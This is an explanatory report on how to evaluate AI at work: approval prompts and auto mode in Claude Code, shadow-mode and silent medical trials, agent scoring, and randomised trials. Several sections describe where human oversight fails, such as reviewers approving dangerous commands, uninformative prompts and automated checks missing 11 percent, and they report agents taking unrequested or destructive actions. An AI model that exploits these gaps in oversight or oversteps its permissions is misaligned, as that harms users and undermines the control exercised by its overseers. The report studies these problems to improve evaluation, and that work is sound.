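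Anthropic also sells the product that did better in its study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran its tests as part of a pilot with Anthropic, so those tests are not fully independent either. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe. He notes that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of its security.

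The tester study is good evidence that people can approve obvious dangers when dangers are rare and prompts are frequent. It doesn't show that developers at work catch only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, or that auto mode is better overall at balancing missed dangers against needless blocks.

### Why two of the figures are not causal

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

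These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk per session. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and serious harm occurs in 63 sessions in each mode. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes are equally risky. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often just because they run longer. If the system instead flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

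The two groups may also have done different work. Anthropic recommends that users review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake could do serious harm.

A similar problem affects the claim that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25 percent more pull requests. These users had chosen auto mode, and developers who already produce a lot of code have the most to gain from fewer interruptions. Auto mode may cause some of the difference, but this comparison can't show how much.

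### What independent studies add

Wu and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check an agent's actions carefully. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant. The measure is broad, since it counts anyone who often did this for just one of seven types of action. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

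Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so there is no sign in the data that they compensated for looser permissions by checking the remaining prompts more carefully.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 percent of respondents thought they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. These answers are hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, 86 percent of whom approved a clearly dangerous command. People may overestimate their own care, or the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, so neither can show which explanation is right.

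#### An experiment with everyday tasks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both missed and needless blocks. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages.

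Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. In a second group, an automated check approved eight necessary actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions and completed 96.9 percent of the necessary ones. Showing people fewer prompts therefore didn't clearly improve their decisions about those that remained.

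A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but there was no reliable time saving once the time spent setting rules was included.

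People in this experiment caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but they faced only 18 actions, described in plain language, and more than a third of those were unrequested. Unrequested actions also aren't necessarily harmful. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 percent allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The gap between the studies suggests that evaluators can't apply a human catch rate from one setting to another.

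#### Prompts that don't give enough information

Paying attention to a prompt helps only if it contains enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved users letting actions run automatically and 31 involved uninformative prompts (some had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These counts can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without an incident.

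*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. A travel clerk who reads an approval prompt carefully might still agree to send a hotel a file called "trip details" without knowing that the agent has added the traveller's passport number, because the prompt doesn't show it.

#### Why more prompts can mean less safety

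*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that requesting approval for more actions can produce a worse outcome. A rough calculation with Anthropic's catch rates shows how. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of them dangerous, and users catch 17 percent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. If the system asks about 20 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, users catch 0.51 dangerous actions on average. If it asks about all 100, with two dangerous actions in each half, they catch 0.44.

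This result depends on the system choosing the right 20 actions to ask about. If those included only two of the dangerous ones, users would catch 0.34, and asking about everything would be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also uses a model instead of observing people, so it shows that extra prompts can backfire but doesn't measure how often they do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain". But it bases this on statements by companies, including Anthropic, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

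### Permission settings that a trial must fix and report

A trial that compares work with and without an AI system should give everyone in the AI group the same permissions, and these should match the intended deployment. To test whether looser permissions help, researchers should instead assign permission settings at random and keep the model and tasks the same.

| Setting | What to fix before the trial | What to report afterwards |
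|---|---|---|
| Access | Files, accounts, tools and network connections the agent can use | Tasks that failed because access was missing |
| Approval | Which actions run, require a prompt or are forbidden, and what each prompt shows | Prompts per task, answering and waiting time, share refused |
| Automated checks | The product version and its rules | Dangerous actions missed and harmless actions blocked |
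| Refusals and unanswered prompts | Whether the agent tries another way, waits or stops | Tasks abandoned or finished by hand |
| Users' control | Whether users can add rules or turn prompts off | How many did so, and when |
| Choice of tasks | The task list, drawn up before anyone learns which setting they will have | Tasks that people kept for themselves |

Requiring a person to approve an action doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is only a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. It recommends recording how quickly reviewers respond and how often they edit or reject proposals, checking a sample of their decisions, and testing reviewers with planted faulty proposals. A trial should also include harmless proposals in this test so that it can report needless rejections.

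If users can change their settings, researchers should still compare them by the setting they were assigned. The most confident users may switch to the automatic setting, so grouping users by the setting they chose would mean the groups were no longer random.

Researchers also have to watch for changes the supplier makes during a trial. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. A trial that ran from July to September without keeping the mode constant could have measured manual approval before that date and automated approval after it, while recording both as the same product.

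## What can a shadow-mode trial show, and what can it not show?

In shadow mode, an AI system cannot affect live work because nobody sees its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, give "silent evaluation" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for what medicine calls a silent trial. This design lets an organisation test a system on its own cases before anyone relies on the answers.

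### Setting up the trial

At the travel desk, a shadow-mode trial would take six steps:

1. Connect the agent to live requests. It gets each request when the clerk does, with the same information attached.
2. Block every effect on the work. Clerks don't see the agent's itineraries, and the agent can't hold seats, send messages or change records.
3. Fix the version, the instructions and any thresholds. (A threshold is the score above which a system raises an alert.)
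4. Record every output, with the time it took, the inputs available at that moment and any failure to produce an answer.
5. Establish the true answers independently. Whoever works out what the right booking was shouldn't know what the agent proposed.
6. Compare the agent's errors with the clerks' errors on the same requests. The clerks' ordinary work is the baseline.

Preventing a system on trial from affecting real work is easy if it only produces a risk score, but harder if it is an agent. Even an agent that can only read may mark a message as read before the clerk has opened it. *AURA* (2026) describes agents that look for faults in recommendation software, and shows one way to limit such effects in ordinary use. Its agents have read-only access to the company's data, and the stage that writes code works on a separate copy of the project. The engineers also keep numbered versions of their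 prompts and test them against past results before changing the model, because a new model can respond differently to the same prompt.

McCradden and colleagues include choosing thresholds among the uses of a silent trial. An organisation can do this and still fix its threshold in advance if it chooses the threshold on early cases and then tests it, unchanged, on later ones. The later cases are needed because a threshold tuned to one set of cases will usually look better on that set than on new cases.

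### A year of hidden predictions at one hospital

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a silent trial of a model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients can catch in hospital. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored the risk for adult inpatients each day across 26,864 hospital stays at University of Michigan Health. Only the researchers could see the scores.

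They had built the model on records from a research database, which typically received new entries between a day and a week late. That was too slow for daily predictions, so they built another data feed with a delay of less than eight hours. At the end of the year they also extracted the same patients' records from the research database. This let them separate how much of any change in performance came from differences in patients and practices between years, and how much came from differences between the two sources' data on the same patients.

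| Measure | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets the infection than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting an infection as 1 and no infection as 0.

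The total fall in AUROC is the sum of the two parts:

0.011 = −0.005 (change of year) + 0.016 (change of data feed)

The 95 percent confidence interval for the total change runs from a fall of 0.056 to a gain of 0.033, so the trial doesn't establish that the model became worse at ranking patients. Nearly all of the deterioration in the Brier score came with the change of year. Both Brier scores are worse than the score of about 0.007 that would result from giving every patient the average risk of 0.7 percent, so the risk scores could help to rank patients but weren't usable as literal probabilities.

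The practical findings are more useful than the small change in AUROC. The model produced no scores on 10 of 356 days because the live feed failed. For a fifth of the model's 8,070 inputs, the live and later data differed on more than 1 percent of patient-days. Differences in medication history mattered most. In an analysis of the first half of the trial, replacing the live medication history with the later version raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

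At the chosen threshold, one in 28 flagged patients developed the infection in the earlier year, compared with one in 38 during the silent trial. Staff who acted on the alerts would have had to check ten more patients for each infection found. Some of that change may be due to chance, because there were only 157 infections in the earlier year and 188 in the later one.

Silent trials can also reveal practical problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends using them to measure delays, performance in patient subgroups, and how often the system meets a kind of patient it can't handle. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists on stored images but failed in Thai clinics, where poor lighting and slow internet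 made it reject images or time out. A silent trial in those clinics could have counted the rejected images and time-outs, but it couldn't have shown how nurses would cope with them in front of a patient.

Performance doesn't always fall in shadow mode. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes one by Schinkel and colleagues (2023) in which a model ran in real time with its output hidden from clinicians. Its performance stayed stable even though the clinical context was changing.

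### A silent trial that failed and led to a repair

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Many cases get better on their own, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model uses ultrasound images to estimate the probability of an obstruction, which could spare some children invasive tests.

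During the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The results were much worse than in the original test:

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
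| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with the file format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The model had flagged every kidney as obstructed. Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes: the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right (42 percent, against 36), and the images looked different. Adding age and kidney side to the model barely helped. They noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Cropping and adjusting the new images like the old ones wasn't enough, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.84.

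Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) cite this trial in *AI as an intervention* and argue that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved time. The figures offer little support for this, because comparing ages and sides would have found real differences that had almost nothing to do with the failure. The original test couldn't have revealed the format problem either, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

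The researchers had tried several repairs on the first trial's data before one worked, so the second trial, on new data, is better evidence that the repair works. But they had also retrained the model before the second trial, and the share of obstructed kidneys was lower (11 percent, down from 26 percent in the first), so the rise from 0.84 to 0.92 can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

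The repaired model still raised many false alarms. The second trial included 75 obstructed kidneys and 636 others, so the model's rates imply about 380 alerts, of which about 74 were correct. About four out of five alerts were therefore wrong, which the AUROC of 0.92 alone would not have shown.

### What published silent trials measure and leave out

In February 2026, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* in *Nature Health*. Of the 891 articles they identified from 2015 to 2025, 75 met their definition of a silent trial. Those 75 differed in their terminology and their reasons for running the trial, and varied widely in what they reported.

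Nearly all the articles in the review reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against true answers established in the clinic, and those that did varied in how thoroughly they checked. The articles also included less about involving patients and staff or how people would interact with the system. Melissa McCradden, a co-author, calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, but the review can't show how often silent trials lead hospitals to abandon a model, because hospitals may not publish trials that end that way.

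McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational AI Trials, an international group that wants to widen the silent trial into a "translational trial" that also covers human factors, fit with hospital operations, costs, law, ethics and environmental effects. The group plans to agree on standards through an international consensus process. No formal guidelines existed in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden says in the same article that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

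Some of this widening is possible while the output stays hidden. Kwong and colleagues measured how long it took to get a prediction (under a minute on average) and asked families about the use of AI in their care. Of 44 respondents, 68 percent supported it, but they had not yet experienced the tool and may feel differently once it affects a decision about their child.

Widening a shadow-mode trial cannot show how reviewers will react to output they don't see. A Kenyan study of a language model already in live use, advising clinicians in 16 primary care clinics, illustrates how much this leaves out. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians graded the model's advice in 1,469 patient records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of these, the recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. In another 118 records, the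 clinician's first draft contained a risk that was gone from the final notes.

If the clinics had run the same system silently, graders could still have found most of the harmful advice, but they could not have measured how much of it would reach the notes. They also could not have counted the benefits, because there would have been no revised drafts. A shadow-mode trial cannot measure real review time, because clinicians do not see the output. An organisation can pay experts to read the hidden output and time them, but they will be reading without a waiting patient or a queue of other work. The trial cannot show the effect on patients' health either, since the output changes nobody's treatment.

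### Why human decisions are an imperfect answer key

The easiest way to score a shadow-mode trial is to count how often the system agrees with the people doing the work. Suppose every travel request has two possible answers and clerks choose the right one 90 percent of the time. An agent that was always right would score 90 percent, while one that copied every clerk decision, mistakes included, would score 100 percent. An agent that was right 95 percent of the time, with errors independent of the clerks', would score 86 percent, which is below its true accuracy.

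People also don't always agree with themselves. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) addresses the same problem in a language model. The researchers train a smaller model to reproduce the original model's recorded decisions, then compare how often the smaller model agrees with the original to how often the original agrees with itself on the same cases. A travel desk could get a similar baseline by giving clerks some old requests a second time. METR used already merged human patches for a similar purpose.

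Later events often provide a better answer key, although staff decisions can still affect it. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, but whether a child has surgery can depend on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. At Michigan, clinicians tested for the infection only when they suspected it, so if the model correctly flagged a patient whose infection nobody suspected, the warning counted as a false alarm.

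Joshi and colleagues give an example in which most patients have no confirmed result to check the AI against. AI may be able to detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity, but confirming the disease requires an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much. Only patients whose doctors ordered an echocardiogram have a confirmed result, and these patients are more likely to be ill.

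Suppose the AI detects 80 percent of diseased hearts and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones. If 30 percent of patients with an echocardiogram have the disease, 77 percent of the AI's alerts in that group are correct. If only 5 percent of all patients with an ECG have it, the share of correct alerts falls to 30 percent. A trial could detect this drop by giving echocardiograms to a random sample of the patients who had only an ECG, where cost and ethics allow.

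Shadow mode avoids one distortion that affects live systems. When staff act on a correct warning and prevent the illness, the warning looks wrong afterwards. El Arab and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) showing that a successful model can appear to deteriorate for this reason. Staff can't act on hidden warnings, but they may still notice the danger themselves and prevent the illness, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

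When no later outcome shows which answer was right, independent experts can judge the cases in which the system and the person disagreed, without knowing which answer came from the system. They should also judge a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed, because otherwise nobody will find the mistakes that both made.

### When an agent leaves the recorded path

A hidden risk score doesn't change what happens to the patient next, so the rest of the record remains a fair test of the prediction. An agent's actions, however, affect what it faces next. Suppose a travel request arrives without a return date. The clerk phones the traveller, learns the return date is Thursday, and books the last flight that day. The agent would have emailed the traveller a choice of three itineraries. The record contains no reply to that email, and everything after the phone call followed from the clerk's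 decision.

Long tasks make this divergence likely. If an agent chooses the same action as the clerk 90 percent of the time, independently at each step, it will match every step of a ten-step record in only 35 percent of cases.

For medical models, Joshi and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation, a statistical method that uses past cases to estimate what would have happened if the system's decisions had been carried out. A common version gives extra weight to cases in which people happened to do what the system would have done. It requires enough of these cases and records of whatever influenced both people's choices and the outcome. These requirements are easier to meet for a single decision about a drug than for a ten-step task, where people may rarely match the system at every step.

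#### Scoring only the next step

Evaluators can replay the record, pause before each human action, prompt the agent for its next action, and compare that with what the human did. They then continue along the recorded path regardless of the agent's answer, so they never need to know what its choice would have led to.

The weakness is that several actions may be equally good. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites and phone apps, derives a formula for how well these scores predict success on the whole task:

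chance of success ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps, and M is the share of recorded steps at which the agent chooses the recorded action. η (eta) is the share at which it chooses a different action that would also have worked. C is at least 1 and grows as the agent spends more of its time in situations that are rare in the records.

For a ten-step task with an M of 90 percent and the most favourable C of 1, the formula guarantees a success rate of 80 percent if η is 8 percent, but only 20 percent if η is 2 percent. The step score is 90 percent in both cases and doesn't measure η. The formula also assumes that every situation the agent reaches is in the records, which is false when a different choice leads to an unrecorded screen.

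Live tests confirm that scoring agents against a recorded path can greatly understate their ability. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites a 2024 agent that completed 12 percent of tasks when it had to match the record and 36 percent on live websites. *UItron* (2025) also reports higher scores in live environments than offline, and suggests that live agents can recover from mistakes that would end an offline test. Detours add steps, however. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), people needed about 8 steps per task on average, while two agents took 15 and 20.

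Step scores can also be too high. After every mistake, the evaluator puts the agent back on the correct path, so the mistake doesn't affect later steps. An agent that would cancel the wrong booking at step three can still get full marks for steps four to ten.

Recording several people's routes through the same task makes the scoring fairer. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, merges these routes into a map of screens and actions. The agent passes if it reaches the end by any mapped route, but it fails if it takes a good route that none of those people took.

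#### Simulating what would have followed

A simulator can supply the missing reply to the agent's email. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does this for coding agents. From a recorded session between a developer and an agent, it builds a simulated user with the developer's goals and writing style, who then works with a new agent. A language model judges which goals the new agent has met. The score also takes account of how much help it needed:

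adjusted score = success × (real messages + 1)/(simulated messages + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. If the real developer sent three further messages and the simulated one had to send seven, the multiplier is 4/8, and a success score of 80 percent becomes 40 percent. The multiplier is a rare attempt to include some of the user's effort in an offline score, but it counts a message that takes two seconds to write the same as one that takes ten minutes.

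*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reduces the computation needed for simulations by reusing the shared opening of a conversation, such as the greeting and identity check, and branching only where the agent's behaviour is likely to change.

All of these results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. In the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real people did. *ConvApparel* (2026), which provides data on shopping conversations, proposes a demanding check in which simulated users talk to an assistant that behaves differently from the one in the training data. If the new assistant is bad, realistic users should become more frustrated and complain more. This check is more relevant to shadow mode than whether the simulator can reproduce old conversations, because a new agent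 also differs from whoever produced the records.

#### Asking people to grade the whole proposal

The agent can instead prepare a complete piece of work, such as an itinerary or a patch, without carrying it out. Experts then grade it alongside what the person did, without knowing which is which. This gives credit for good solutions, even those that look nothing like the person's. It takes a lot of expert time, and the experts still have to guess what would have happened if the agent's work had been used. They can see that a connection is tight, for example, but not whether the traveller would have missed it.

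A shadow-mode trial works best for agents that hand over their work after a few steps. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners with deployed systems for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that 68 percent of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent were assessed mainly by human evaluation. If an agent stops for approval after drafting an itinerary, the trial can test everything up to that point without anyone having to guess the traveller's reply.

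| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the next step | Comparing versions cheaply on many records | Marks good alternatives as wrong and hides the effects of mistakes |
| Simulation | Long tasks with many replies | Simulated people and systems may react unrealistically |
| Grading whole proposals | Work that ends in a draft or a plan | Takes expert time, and experts must guess the consequences |

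### How much does a trial without severe errors prove?

Suppose a travel desk checks 600 shadow-mode itineraries and finds no severe error, such as a booking in the wrong name. The true rate could still be above zero. If each itinerary has a probability p of containing a severe error, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in 600 is (1 − p)^600. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

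(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percent

For large samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. A desk that makes 10,000 bookings a year could still face up to about 50 severe errors a year before review. Whether that is low enough for live use depends on how much damage each error would do and how many the clerks would catch. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the desk would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error.

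The number of independent cases is often smaller than the number of outputs. If 40 employees travel to the same conference, a single misunderstanding about the venue could make all 40 bookings wrong. Kwong and colleagues' second silent trial had 711 observations but only 202 patients, because children had repeated scans and sometimes two affected kidneys. If a trial of that size found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 0.4 percent with all observations treated as independent, but 1.5 percent with each patient counted only once.

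Subgroup samples can be very small. Kwong and colleagues report that their model flagged 100 percent of obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval from 100 to 100 percent, but there were only six such observations. Even if all six were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 39 percent, the 95 percent upper bound given by solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05.

The rule also assumes that the people checking the 600 itineraries would have noticed any severe error. If they would have spotted only half of the severe errors, the limit doubles to about 1 percent.

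## How are controlled trials of AI at work designed, and what have they found?

Unlike shadow mode, a controlled trial can show whether staff finish sooner or patients recover. Researchers first have to choose the unit of assignment, which is what they randomly assign to AI or no AI. At the travel desk, they could randomize each request, so that every clerk handles some requests with the agent and some without. They could also randomize the clerks, so that each one works either with or without the agent throughout the trial. In medicine, they can randomize each patient.

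| Unit of assignment | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Each worker works both ways, so differences in skill cancel out | Workers hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
| Worker | Nobody has to switch between two ways of working | Chance differences between a small number of workers affect the result |
| Patient | Large, similar groups, whose later health researchers can compare | Staff may carry over what they learn from AI to patients in the other group |

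### Assignment by task: METR's first developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but were free to choose other tools or none.

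METR assigned tasks, rather than developers, to each group, which let it compare each developer with themselves. Developers differ greatly in speed, so if METR had put eight developers in each group, one unusually fast developer could have changed the result.

METR also fixed the list of tasks before randomizing them and measured how long each one took. Developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks with AI, so a trial that counted lines of code would have shown a large gain.

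Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The raw averages differed by more, 34 percent, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of AI among tasks of similar forecast difficulty. As a rough illustration, if the AI group's tasks would have taken 13 percent longer even without AI, dividing 1.34 by 1.13 gives about 1.19, or a 19 percent increase due to AI.

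#### What developers believed and how they spent their time

| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, even after weeks of using it. This error is hard for developers to notice because they don't do the same task twice from scratch.

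The researchers labelled developers' activities in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead wrote prompts, waited for the AI (4 percent of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up its output (9 percent). They were also idle for somewhat more of the time. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code, so probably only a small share of the output they checked was usable.

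Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The projects were also large and complex, and the AI was unreliable. The researchers caution that this part of the analysis is speculative because it further divides a small dataset.

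The developers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased the result. But they believed AI was saving them time, so this bias would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

The 19 percent figure is dated because the models tested are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues also warned at the time that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might gain a lot from AI. The trial is still good evidence that experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

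### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considers the results unreliable.

| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
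|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the more serious problem is that the experiment left out some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

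For example, a hypothetical developer has eight tasks that each take 60 minutes by hand and 57 with AI, and two that each take 240 minutes by hand and 60 with AI. AI would cut her total time from 16 hours to 9.6, or by 40 percent. If she submits only the eight shorter tasks, the experiment will correctly find a 5 percent reduction for those tasks but understate the reduction across all her work.

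Dropping tasks after they have been randomly assigned is worse, because it makes the comparison unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks assigned without AI, the average time for the remaining ones falls, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

METR also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to report how long they had spent on each task.

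METR thinks that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates are probably too low. The direction of the bias is plausible, but its size is unknown. Developers who refuse to work without AI expect large gains, but developers in the first trial also expected gains and were slower with AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help, and that the tasks they held back from the experiment would have shown above-average gains.

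#### Giving everyone the same task

METR considered assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, because they could end up doing every task without AI. Another option was to give everyone the same task, so that nobody could choose what to submit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of a fixed-task design. METR randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

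Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing. But this also means the result only compares two models and can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The 1.8-fold speed-up is in active human time, so elapsed time didn't necessarily fall by as much.

A single task may also suit AI unusually well. Becker and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier experiment, which found a 56 percent speed-up when developers used AI to write a basic web server. AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training, and most professional work is less self-contained.

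### Assignment by clinician: the Penda Health trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups at random. Each group consisted of all the patients of one clinician, because a clinician can't forget the AI's advice about the previous patient in the way that a developer can switch an AI tool off for the next task.

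The trial took place in 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training instead of a full medical degree. Between April and July 2025, 52 of them worked with AI Consult and 51 without it. The tool uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on the severity of any problem it detects. Clinicians can ignore the advice.

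The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Neither the callers nor the doctors who decided what counted as a failure knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the control group. After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial didn't establish a benefit.

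#### Why the crude and adjusted results differ

The crude percentages suggest that AI made things slightly worse, and the adjusted result suggests that it made them better. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. In this invented example, the AI group has a failure rate a quarter lower in each clinic, but a higher rate overall:

| | With AI | Without AI |
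|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

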